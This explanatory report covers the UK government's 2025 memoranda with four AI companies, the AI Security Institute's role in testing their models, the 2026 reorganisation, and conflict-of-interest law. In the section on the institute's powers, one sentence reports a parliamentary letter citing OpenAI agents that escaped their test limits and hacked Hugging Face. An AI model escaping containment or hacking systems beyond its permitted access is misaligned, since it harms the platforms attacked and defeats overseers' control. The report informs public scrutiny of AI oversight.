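# UK government memoranda with AI companies that combine security research, investment and public-service adoption

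## The institute, the department and the four agreements

In 2025 the UK government signed memoranda of understanding with the AI companies Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such memoranda state shared intentions and create no legal obligations. All four cover ways to use the company's AI in public services, as well as research with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that studies and tests advanced AI. OpenAI's adds possible participation in data-centre projects, and Google DeepMind's adds automated laboratories. Critics see a conflict of interest because the government that tests these companies' models for danger also hopes to use their products and attract their investment.

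The first agreement is the plainest example. On 13 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), a text of about a page. The two sides agreed to explore how advanced AI tools could help people find government information and services online, and to continue their research, through the institute, into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. Anthropic makes the Claude models, so the government was testing the work of a company that was also a possible supplier. This raises the questions of whether a government can both test a company's models and adopt its products well, and whether it matters that one minister signed for both in the same document.

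### What the institute can and cannot do

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to succeed its Frontier AI Taskforce. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists three jobs for it: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. Staff might test whether a model would help a malicious user carry out a cyber attack or make a chemical weapon, whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to break them, or whether it can deceive the people operating it.

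Ministers had two reasons for testing AI models inside government. First, the companies that built the best models did most of the testing themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. Second, tests that bear on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers wanted external evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", which is a fair standard for judging the agreements that a later government signed.

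The AI Security Institute concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models for testing before their release. In the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), ministers warned company leaders about AI-assisted attacks and cited the institute's tests showing a marked advance in offensive cyber capability in Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

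The institute is not a regulator and has no say over what a company releases. Ministers stated at the outset that it would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. A developer can therefore release a model despite a worrying test result, or decline to share the model with the institute at all. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still had no legal power to compel companies to share models and relied on their goodwill.

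In July 2025 a parliamentary question raised the possibility of statutory powers for the institute. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and she offered the institute no new powers. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) is a letter of 4 September to the AI minister from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grew.

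### One department with two tasks

When Kyle signed the Anthropic memorandum, the institute was part of his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was also in charge of getting more AI built and used in Britain. A single junior minister was responsible for both areas. The UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government* lists the AI Security Institute, AI regulation, "AI opportunities" and digital public services among the responsibilities of the post, which Feryal Clark held from 2024 to 2025.

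The Institute for Government, a think tank, called DSIT "a department that made sense" because it brought related policy areas together and sharpened the focus on them. The mixture of aims also predates 2025. The institute's founding paper, published in 2023, argued that its work to make advanced AI safer would enable wider adoption.

In January 2025 the government launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth programme with ministers' political backing. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, said the plan aimed to create one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world. The plan introduced AI Growth Zones, areas that the government designates for faster building of data centres. It also covered attracting skilled people and leaving most regulation to existing regulators. The three memoranda that followed Anthropic's all mention the plan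 by name.

In a letter to Onwurah on the day of that statement, Kyle (2025) wrote that Britain would not be able to seize the opportunity of AI "unless we mitigate its potential risks". On this view, testing serves growth, so a department can pursue both without conflict. That holds over the long run and whenever a test leads a company to fix a fault quietly before release. The argument is weaker when an unwelcome result would embarrass a company that the same department is trying to bring to Britain.

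DSIT also created a Sovereign AI unit. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the unit was formed after the plan came out. "Sovereign" here means that the country has some control over the AI capability. By July 2025 the government had set aside up to £500 million for sovereign AI, to back British companies and work with foreign ones such as OpenAI.

*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a UK government press release of 14 February 2025, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, that it would gain a team working on criminal misuse of AI, and that the government had reached an agreement with Anthropic "to help grow the economy". The government described the agreement as the work of the Sovereign AI unit and promised more like it with other leading companies, as a step towards higher productivity. It also expected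 the renamed institute to raise public confidence in AI and so "drive its uptake across the economy".

So the government credited a unit on the growth side of the department with an agreement that also covered the institute's research. The press release shows that ministers wanted the public to see the two subjects together. But a line in a press release does not establish who drafted the paragraph on the institute, which was already working with Anthropic before the memorandum.

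The institute's work changed somewhat with its name, although Kyle said in the release that it "won't change". The founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the early subjects for testing, but Kyle also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he assigned to other parts of his department. The institute still does some of the wider social research, studying how AI systems influence people's views and how society can withstand the spread of these systems.

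### Why a memorandum and not a contract

A minister can sign a memorandum without a budget or a tender, before anybody knows which projects will work, and the department stays free to buy from somebody else later. Unlike a contract, a memorandum does not fix what one side will deliver and what the other will pay, and neither side can go to court over it. It also avoids procurement law, which usually requires a department to let rival suppliers compete when it wants to buy something.

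The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) states these limits most fully. The agreement involves no financial commitments and does not oblige either side to pursue a commercial deal. Taking part is meant to neither help nor harm the company in future competitions for government work. The company gains a public relationship with ministers and a route into departments, while the government sees new technology early and has an agreement to announce.

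The drawback is that nobody can hold either side to much. In March 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan (2026), the responsible minister, named none in his answer, *Artificial Intelligence*. He said instead that Anthropic was developing an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, and that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice. He also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each dealt with dozens of vulnerabilities that the institute's staff had helped to find before release. Practical work had evidently gone ahead on both sides of the agreements, whatever their legal force.

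The four signings ran from February to December 2025.

| Company | Date of signature | For the government | For the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 February 2025 | Peter Kyle | Dario Amodei |
| Cohere | No date in the text; announced 15 June, published 16 June 2025 | No name in the text | No name in the text |
| OpenAI | 21 July 2025 | Peter Kyle | Sam Altman |
| Google DeepMind | No date in the text; published 11 December 2025 | Liz Kendall | Demis Hassabis |

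The agreement with Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, differs from the other three. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) carries no signatures. The British and Canadian prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Mark Carney, announced it in Ottawa, along with a separate memorandum between Canada and Cohere, in the UK government's *Joint statement* (2025). According to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, met both leaders there.

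The OpenAI signing is easier to date, because the UK government announced it the same day in *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. For the agreement with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the best evidence is the government's press release of 11 December, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, in which officials described the ink as "barely dry". Kendall, who had by then replaced Kyle, therefore probably signed it that day or very shortly before. It is the only one of the four agreements with a fixed term, 36 months, which takes it to about December 2028. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a companion document, the institute's own research memorandum with the company, and called it part of DSIT's broader partnership.

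The government also has an AI memorandum with NVIDIA, which is best known for designing the chips that AI systems run on. Narayan (2026), in *Government Departments*, listed the government's AI memoranda in March 2026 as those with NVIDIA and the same four companies.

### The break-up of DSIT in 2026

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, which had signed the four agreements, on his first day as Prime Minister in July 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*. Kendall left the government, and the post of technology secretary ended with the department.

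The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, took over AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute, according to *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet from late July. The old business department became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). A letter from three ministers in September gave more detail, but a few policy areas remained unassigned and some staff did not yet know where they would work. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that BIST would control AI growth, investment and infrastructure, while the institute and the rollout of AI in the civil service would go to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The letter and the fact sheet agree, because that office is a new body containing No 10 and the core of the Cabinet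 Office. The Sovereign AI unit also went to BIST, as Computer Weekly reported in July.

The AI Security Institute now belongs to the centre of government, and the Cabinet Office has been announcing its business since the summer. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), for example, announced a renewed partnership with the institute's Canadian counterpart. But in October 2026 the institute's homepage still described it as a directorate of DSIT. So did the foot of the page for the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by de Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's directors, which was posted at the end of November. The description appears to come from a template that nobody has updated.

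The institute's move to the Cabinet Office matters to the argument about conflicting roles. In 2025 one secretary of state was responsible for the institute, AI investment and bringing AI into public services. Investment now sits in a different department from the institute, but public-sector adoption moved to the Cabinet Office with it. The Cabinet Office also contains a new AI Taskforce, whose brief includes growth and the transformation of public services.

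The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also has a post in both the Cabinet Office and BIST. He kept his brief from DSIT and now attends Cabinet. The two departments jointly issued his October speech on AI security, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. She gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. Her new posts, as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, are limited to safety and security.

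## What each memorandum says

The four memoranda have the same legal form and several subjects in common, but each also differs in what it covers. Cohere's has a section on defence, which Anthropic's does not cover. Google DeepMind's covers automated laboratories and a version of its Gemini model for education in England. Only the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions AI Growth Zones, so the complaint that the government put security research and data-centre investment in one document fits the OpenAI agreement far better than the other three. All four, however, combine security research with public-sector use.

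The table compares the clauses by subject and keeps close to the original verbs.

| Subject | Anthropic | Cohere | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research with the institute | Will continue existing research on capabilities and security risks | May explore research, for example on societal resilience | May expand the existing partnership, with a new programme for sharing technical information | Will deepen existing work, with "priority technical access" to frontier models |
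| Public-sector use | Exploring better online access to government information and services | Will explore tools for civil servants; may pilot them across departments | Will look for uses across government, possibly including justice and education | Will explore "Gemini for Government"; will seek to develop a Gemini version based on England's curriculum |
| Infrastructure and investment | Intends to explore "securing the supply chain" for AI and "future infrastructure" | No clause | Will look for ways to deliver the government's priorities; may explore taking part in AI Growth Zones | Will support the launch of automated laboratories; no data-centre clause |
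| Science and talent | Intends to explore scientific uses and help for start-ups and universities | Will support two fellowship programmes and give fellows access to models | May explore new research infrastructure; may offer skills workshops | Will give UK scientists priority access to AI tools; will help choose datasets to prepare |
| Defence | No clause | Will exchange good practice and explore uses; might inform policy positions | May work on "defence and security" | No defence clause; will explore AI for national cyber resilience |

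### How firm the promises are

The phrase "memorandum of understanding" has no specific meaning in English law, according to *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)*, a University of Cambridge guide for staff. A document with that title is still a contract if it contains an offer, an acceptance and an intention to create legal relations. Each of these four memoranda rules that out with a sentence near the end describing it as voluntary and not legally binding.

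"Will" is about the strongest verb to expect in a non-binding memorandum. Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, recommended that non-binding documents use "will" where a treaty would use "shall", and that their provisions express intentions rather than obligations. Hill, a treaty lawyer who advises the Foreign Office, was writing about agreements between states, but the drafters of the AI memoranda followed the same convention. "Shall" appears only in the data-protection paragraph of Google DeepMind's memorandum, where the law binds both sides anyway.

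The commitments vary in strength with their wording. Cohere "will provide fellows with access" to its latest models, which anyone could later check by asking a fellow. Google DeepMind "will seek to develop" a version of Gemini for England's curriculum, so an honest attempt would be enough even if it failed. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud "will explore" an offer for government departments, which a few meetings would satisfy. The weakest wording, "may include exploring", applies to OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones and to Cohere's research with the institute, and the parties could comply with it by doing nothing.

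The memoranda are not consistently firmer on adoption and investment than on security, as one might expect if the government had cared only about the commercial side. In OpenAI's, the specific plans for data centres and for the institute are about equally tentative. In Google DeepMind's, access for the institute is among the firmest promises, while the possible sale to departments is among the loosest. Cohere's comes closest to favouring the commercial side, since the company promises model access to research fellows but only a possible conversation to the institute.

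The companies make most of the firm promises, most of which concern access to models or tools. The UK government makes very few promises of its own. In its memorandum with Anthropic, it promises to prioritise the public's needs, privacy and trust when it introduces AI services. It does not promise to buy anything from any of the four companies.

### Research with the institute

Anthropic's memorandum has one sentence on the institute. The company and DSIT "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and will work together to reduce those risks. The wording is firm because the work was already under way. The clause adds no new access and does not describe the existing work.

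OpenAI's section on the subject opens with a general promise to collaborate on understanding and reducing risks. It lists specific activities only as things the collaboration "may include", namely a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute, joint safety research, and work on safeguards. The section also provides for deeper knowledge of model capabilities and risks "across government", so the drafters did not intend technical information only for the institute's staff. That is sensible, since a department that buys an AI system ought to know its weaknesses.

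The UK government's memorandum with Cohere gives the AI Security Institute the smallest role of the four. The two sides will advance the science and standards of AI security for the benefit of the public "and the UK AI industry", which may include exploring research with the institute. Unlike the other three memoranda, this one mentions no existing work between the company and the institute. This may be because the institute focuses on frontier models, which are not Cohere's main business.

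The UK government's memorandum with Google DeepMind goes furthest. The company and the institute will share more technical information about what frontier models can do and how they affect the world, including signs that AI progress is accelerating, economic effects and new security risks. They will also jointly research safety, security and societal resilience, and Google DeepMind will provide "priority technical access to its frontier models".

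The memorandum does not define that phrase. Priority could mean that the institute receives a model before customers do, or only that the company answers its requests quickly. Technical access could mean the ordinary product with higher usage limits, or a version without safeguards that lets testers see what the model could do if somebody removed them. No clause sets a number of days or specifies whether access begins before release. A similar phrase, "priority access", describes what British scientists will receive, and the UK government acknowledged in its press release that the department and the company still had to "determine priority access".

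None of the four clauses on the institute mentions testing or evaluation, although testing advanced AI was the first job ministers gave it. The closest reference is in the infrastructure section of OpenAI's memorandum, which aims to strengthen Britain's ability to train, evaluate and deploy models. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to keep working with the institute to "research and evaluate AI capabilities", which is closer to the institute's actual work.

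The memoranda describe the institute as a research partner, while critics worry about its role as an examiner. The texts contain no terms for tests, so a company can hardly have used them to negotiate easier ones. But they also don't clearly commit a company to keep sharing its models before release.

### Public-sector use

The adoption clauses became broader after the first agreement. Anthropic's covers only how people find government information and services online, and aims to develop good practice for the public sector. Cohere's is about civil servants' work and covers administration, productivity, and data analysis in fields such as health. The Government Digital Service and the Incubator for AI, an in-house government group that makes AI software for departments, might help to build and test tools.

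OpenAI's clause is the broadest. The company and DSIT will look for uses of advanced models throughout government and in the private sector, so the department agreed to help find business customers as well as public ones. They may work on "sovereign solutions" in justice, defence and security, and education technology. They may also explore how to deploy AI in line with UK safety standards, run workshops on AI skills, and ask the public for its views. The text names no department other than DSIT and gives no example of a task that an OpenAI model would do in a court or a school.

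Google DeepMind's adoption clause is more concrete. Its memorandum is the only one of the four to name a product for public servants, "Gemini for Government", and the only one to involve a sales arm, the computing services business Google Cloud. The company may also lend engineers to departments and to the Incubator for AI. Although the clause still uses the verb "explore", it looks more like the beginning of a sale than the other adoption clauses do.

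Under the education clause, Google DeepMind will try to build a version of Gemini around England's national curriculum and to meet the government's safety expectations for education. It will also support research on how AI affects teaching and learning. The government would be setting a safety standard for a product whose development it had encouraged. Critics see a similar but larger conflict in the institute's position, though this one would exist without the institute.

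### Infrastructure and investment

Under its memorandum, OpenAI will work with DSIT to identify "potential routes" to deliver the infrastructure priorities of the AI Opportunities Action Plan. This may include exploring whether OpenAI takes part in AI Growth Zones. They may also explore building research facilities that use AI, in areas of shared strategic interest. The memorandum does not specify a site, an amount of computing power or a date. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* describes that later computing project as following the memorandum, so this tentative clause had some use as a starting point.

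Anthropic's memorandum has one line that might concern investment, in a list of opportunities the two sides intend to explore: "Securing the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure". "Securing" could mean protecting these things from attack or making sure that Britain obtains them. Either reading could include a data centre, but the line does not mention one, and calling it an investment clause would overstate it.

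Cohere's memorandum with the UK has no infrastructure clause, and a comparison with Canada suggests that the omission was deliberate. Under its separate memorandum with the Canadian government, Cohere would develop its commitment to building advanced data centres in Canada, according to the UK government's *Joint statement between the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2025). BetaKit reported that the Canadian clause built on the 240 million Canadian dollars that the Canadian government had already invested in Cohere.

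Google DeepMind's memorandum has no data-centre clause either. The company commits to supporting the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, a broader agreement between the two governments on science and technology. The infrastructure the memorandum covers is laboratories. DSIT and the company will "support the launch of automated R&D and lab facilities" in Britain and deal with practical obstacles to setting them up.

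### Science, talent and defence

Google DeepMind's science clauses are the most detailed. British researchers will receive priority access to four tools, which the company describes in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). AlphaEvolve designs algorithms, AlphaGenome helps to interpret DNA, WeatherNext forecasts the weather, and AI co-scientist acts as a virtual research collaborator. The company will also keep helping the government decide which scientific datasets to prepare for use with AI, for example in fusion energy. In February 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that many of the commitments, including the one on datasets, were still in their early phases (Parallel Parliament, *DeepMind*, 2026).

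Cohere will help train people by supporting two DSIT fellowship programmes. AI Pioneer teaches AI skills to researchers in other fields, who then apply them to a problem in their own subject. AI Global brings AI researchers from abroad to work in Britain. Cohere will give fellows expert support and access to its models. This also benefits the company, since researchers who learn on its models may keep using them.

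Anthropic and the government intend to explore scientific uses of AI that build on British research and "data assets", and to support start-ups and universities with Anthropic's tools. They also plan to use the company's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, as evidence about AI in the economy. The government would be relying on a company's figures about its own product, though few other organisations could supply such data.

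A memorandum can also cover just one such subject. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* (2025), from the same month as Cohere's, is meant to build a workforce with AI skills.

Only Cohere's memorandum has a separate section on defence. The government and Cohere will exchange good practice and explore "ambitious, safe, and responsible adoption of AI in defence contexts". This might include training and "informing the development of policy positions". Governments often consult companies about policy, but this line gives a possible supplier a recognised part in shaping policy on the use of what it sells. The line is unrelated to the institute.

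OpenAI's memorandum only lists "defence and security" among possible areas for joint work. Google DeepMind's has a clause on national cyber resilience, under which the company and the government will explore ways to find and fix threats at scale. The clause is in the same section as the institute's research, so the company appears there both as a developer whose models need study and as a possible provider of security tools.

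### Where the announcements go further

On the day of the OpenAI signing, the UK government announced that the company would "share more technical information" with the institute. The memorandum lists this only as something the collaboration may include. The press release also mentioned possible OpenAI investment in AI Growth Zones, while the memorandum uses the vaguer word "participation". Kyle went further, saying the partnership would bring more of OpenAI's work to Britain, creating well-paid jobs and "driving investment in infrastructure". The memorandum has no clause on the company's staff or offices.

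OpenAI (2025) described the memorandum more carefully than the minister did, calling its contents "non-binding commitments to explore". Alongside the agreement, it confirmed a plan to expand its London office, which then had more than 100 staff.

The largest gap concerns Google DeepMind's laboratory. The government announced in its press release that the company would open its first automated research laboratory in Britain in 2026, with a focus on new superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Hassabis and his co-authors added that robots there would make and analyse hundreds of materials a day. The memorandum does not mention this laboratory, only support for "automated R&D and lab facilities" in general. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the department, told the House of Lords that the company was paying for all of it and that the government had no part in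 running it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She called it an independent initiative "announced alongside" the memorandum. The memorandum also omits Google's £5 billion investment in Britain, which the government mentioned in the same press release.

The press release and the company's post both mentioned joint research but not priority technical access for the institute, which is the strongest security clause in any of the four memoranda. On education, Hassabis and colleagues promised less than the memorandum does, writing that the company was "exploring how to tailor" Gemini to complement the curriculum. The memorandum says the company will seek to develop such a version.

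The two earlier agreements differ less from the public statements about them. Anthropic announced that the collaboration "will also establish best practices" for AI in the public sector, whereas the memorandum aims to advance them. The announcement also named Claude, which the memorandum does not, and listed public bodies that already used the model, including Swindon Borough Council. Cohere (2025) stated that Canada and Britain "will leverage" its technology to improve government services, although Britain had agreed only to explore such uses. The two prime ministers said that Cohere would expand in Britain under the UK memorandum, and that both memoranda reflected existing work on AI tools "in security and intelligence". The British memorandum refers to the company's "ongoing and future commitment" to the country but does not mention intelligence work.

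Most of these additions concern investment, jobs or sales, so ministers took public credit for more commercial benefit than the companies had agreed to in writing. Anyone who relies on the press releases will overestimate what the memoranda contain. But the press releases are good evidence of what ministers hoped to gain, and a minister who has announced an investment has a reason to want it to happen, even if it isn't in the memorandum.

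### The parties and the term

Google DeepMind's memorandum is the only one with a section of general terms. It lasts 36 months from the date of the last signature. Hill's examples of agreements between states include clauses that let either side leave with six months' written notice. None of the AI memoranda has such a clause, although either side could stop without one.

The general terms also identify the legal parties as the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, "acting on behalf of the Crown", and Google LLC of Mountain View, California, which the text then calls "Google DeepMind". Google itself is therefore the party that will give the institute access to frontier models and explore an offer of Gemini to government departments. The other memoranda use the companies' everyday names and do not identify a legal entity.

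The government abolished the Secretary of State's post and department about seven months into the agreement's 36 months. The reference to the Crown suggests the agreement continues, but no clause specifies who takes over the department's role.

### What none of the texts contains

No memorandum specifies a sum of money. By contrast, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for work on biological threats.

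The OpenAI memorandum also sets no targets. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal* reported that Onwurah, the committee chair, called the agreement "very thin on detail". She wanted to know which public data the company could use for training. The memorandum doesn't mention data, but the department told journalists that OpenAI would get no access to government datasets. Narayan repeated in September 2025 that the memorandum gave no access to public data, according to Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025). Google DeepMind's memorandum, published that December, prohibits processing personal data without a separate data-sharing agreement.

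The most important omissions for the institute concern its independence. No clause gives it the right to publish what it finds about a company's models, or gives the company the right to prevent publication. None of the companies accepts a duty to submit a model, before or after release. No rule keeps the institute's testers out of talks about public contracts and investment, or stops the officials who conduct those talks from asking about unpublished test results. Google DeepMind's memorandum has a sentence on organisational conflicts of interest, but it concerns future procurement.

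The texts also contain no trade between the subjects. No clause makes the institute's access depend on a purchase, or a purchase on access.

Some of the missing rules may exist elsewhere. All four memoranda leave any binding agreements between the two sides unaffected, and the institute has its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind. A confidential contract could set out what the institute may publish or when it receives a model, but Parliament and the public could not check it. Narayan referred MPs to the published texts in his March 2026 answer about deliverables.

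## Conflict of interest and the argument that the roles conflict

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a second interest could improperly influence how someone carries out a duty. It can exist without misconduct. A judge whose brother is on trial has a conflict even if she would have treated him fairly. Critics of the memoranda therefore have to identify a duty, a second interest, and a way for the interest to affect the duty, but they don't have to prove that anyone softened a test result.

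The UK government's *Guidance on Conflicts of Interest* (2024), which is for public bodies that buy things, distinguishes between actual, potential and perceived conflicts. In its examples, an official who scores bids while owning shares in one of the bidders has an actual conflict. If her husband runs a company that is buying a bidder, the conflict is potential, since it will arise only if the purchase goes through. A perceived conflict is one that a reasonable person would wrongly believe to exist. In everyday speech a "perceived" conflict might be real, but a minister who uses the word in the guidance's sense is denying that there is a conflict.

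### Personal and organisational conflicts

The shareholder and the husband are examples of personal conflicts, in which an individual has a private interest. An organisational conflict arises from an organisation's own roles and dealings, and can exist even if nobody who works there stands to gain financially. American procurement law covers organisational conflicts in detail because federal agencies often hire one firm to help them choose or check another.

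GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also rules on complaints from companies that lose government contracts. One such ruling, GAO's *The Jones/Hill Joint Venture* (2001), divides organisational conflicts into three groups:

- **Unequal access to information:** a firm learns something non-public while working on one government contract, and this could help it to win another.
- **Biased ground rules:** a firm helps to write the requirements for a contract and could tilt them in its own favour.
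- **Impaired objectivity:** a firm has to evaluate its own work or that of a related company.

Unequal access and biased ground rules mainly harm rival bidders, while impaired objectivity harms the government because it can no longer rely on the advice it gets. The complaint about the AI Security Institute mostly concerns impaired objectivity.

These categories come from rulings, not the main regulation. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5*, in the version effective from March 2026, has rules and examples for all three situations but does not name them. Congress asked for definitions in a 2022 law, and three federal agencies proposed some in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a later rewrite of the regulation left the definitions out, with a policy to follow. Meanwhile, GAO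 has kept using the categories. In a May 2025 ruling described in Inside Government Contracts' *A Tale of Two Impaired Objectivity Investigations* (2025), GAO rejected a complaint because the official in charge had seriously considered whether the winner had a conflict.

The Jones/Hill case shows how a conflict can arise inside government. The US Navy was deciding whether to hire a contractor to run services at an air station in California or keep the work in-house. A Navy employee and an outside consultant wrote the description of the work that companies had to bid on, then wrote the Navy's competing in-house plan, which won. The Navy said it had kept the teams for the two documents apart, but the employee testified that he had written the description himself. GAO upheld the losing company's complaint without needing to find that the employee had any private financial interest.

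GAO's earlier ruling in *Aetna Government Health Plans, Inc.; Foundation Health Federal Services, Inc* (1995) is closer to the institute's situation. It concerned a health-care contract for military families worth more than $2.5 billion. A consulting firm, Lewin-VHI, helped the agency evaluate the bids. One bidder, QualMed, had offered a subcontract worth about $183 million to a company with the same owner as Lewin-VHI. The two sister companies agreed not to communicate about the contract, and the evaluators had no direct financial interest in the result. Lewin-VHI's staff also left some of the mental health scoring to another consultant, but they attended the meetings about those scores and argued against them as "devil's advocates", and some scores changed. QualMed won the contract, and GAO ruled that the precautions had not been enough.

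The American rules have limited authority here because they apply to contractors, and the institute is part of the British government. In the Navy case, GAO acknowledged that the rules do not bind government employees but found them "instructive" for judging whether an agency had avoided conflicts. They are useful for the memoranda in the same way, since they provide well-tested terms for describing conflicts of interest.

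### What UK procurement law covers

Section 81 of the UK's *Procurement Act 2023* requires public bodies to take all reasonable steps to identify actual and potential conflicts of interest in a procurement and keep them under review. The duty covers the interests of ministers and anyone who influences a decision, whether those interests are personal, professional or financial, direct or indirect.

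Under section 82, the public body must take all reasonable steps to stop a conflict from giving a supplier an unfair advantage or disadvantage. If an unfair advantage cannot be avoided, or the supplier refuses to take the steps needed, the body must exclude the supplier from the competition. Section 83 requires a written conflicts assessment before the body publishes a tender notice. The body must later confirm publicly that it prepared the assessment, but does not have to publish it.

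The conflict-of-interest duties in section 82 of the Procurement Act 2023 came into force on 24 February 2025, eleven days after Kyle and Amodei signed the first memorandum. The timing makes little difference, because a memorandum that commits nobody to buy anything is not a procurement. The duties would apply once a department began planning a purchase large enough for the Act to cover.

The Act is poorly suited to organisational conflicts. Under section 81, the conflict must be that of a minister or a person acting for the public body. The guidance describes the danger as the influence of "external or private interests". A department's wish to attract investment is neither, since it is government policy. An official whose job is to win that investment arguably has a "professional" interest in pleasing the company, but the guidance has no example like this, and this reading would still apply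 only to a procurement.

### Three hard cases

**An official negotiates a pilot of a company's AI in a public service and also comments on the institute's draft evaluation of that company's model.** She owns no shares and has been offered no job, but she wants the pilot to go ahead and a harsh evaluation could stop it, so this looks like impaired objectivity. Somebody else wrote the draft, but that does not help much because her comments could still influence it. Similarly, Lewin-VHI's staff did not assign all the scores, but they could still affect them by arguing.

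Her comments could also be useful, as she may know how the department will use the model and notice that a test does not match that use. Unless somebody keeps the comments, it can be hard to tell later whether she corrected facts, which is harmless, or asked for gentler wording, which is not. If the pilot led to a purchase, the Procurement Act would protect rival bidders but not the evaluation.

A department could use the institute's test results to score bids for a contract. This might be sensible, as the buyer ought to know whether a model's safeguards work, but it might also be unfair. A company that has worked with the institute for years may know what the tests look like, which would be unequal access to information. If the company helped design the tests, the ground rules might be biased. A company whose models the institute has never tested would have no score.

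This example can arise without any individual having a conflict of interest, so the Act's duties on conflicts may not apply. The remedy is to give every bidder the same tests and the same notice of them. The terms on which the company shared its secrets also matter. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contractor that sees other firms' confidential information while advising the government may use it only for the purpose those firms intended when they supplied it. By that standard, the institute should not pass what it learned in confidential safety tests to a purchasing team without the company's agreement.

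**Suppose a tester at the institute owns shares in a company whose model she is testing.** This is an actual, personal conflict, and the easiest of these cases to resolve. She can sell the shares, or her manager can move her to another company's model. The general rules for public servants, such as the Civil Service Code, cover her. Even here, the Procurement Act would normally matter only if her results influenced a decision about a contract, because a safety test is not itself a purchase.

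### Hogarth and Clifford

The government has dealt with similar personal conflicts. In June 2023, Ian Hogarth, a partner in the investment firm Plural, began chairing the taskforce that later became the institute. He owned stakes in Anthropic and three smaller AI companies, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, all of which fell within the taskforce's work. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out what he agreed to do about these stakes.

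He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their value on the date he became chair, so that he would not benefit from any later rise. He arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold a stake in Faculty, another AI company, although officials did not consider it within the taskforce's scope. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information with outside interests. He kept his job at Plural, but agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope.

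These are strong precautions for a personal conflict, and the department published them. The published version dates from February 2025, about a week after the department signed its memorandum with Anthropic. By then the chair no longer had a financial interest in Anthropic's success, but the department had publicly announced an interest of its own, which a register of the chair's investments does not cover.

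Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. In September 2026 it became public that he was taking a senior job at Anthropic dealing with governments and planned to stay on at ARIA. In her House of Commons committee's letter of 4 September, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest", since much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported Anthropic's view that the two jobs would not conflict.

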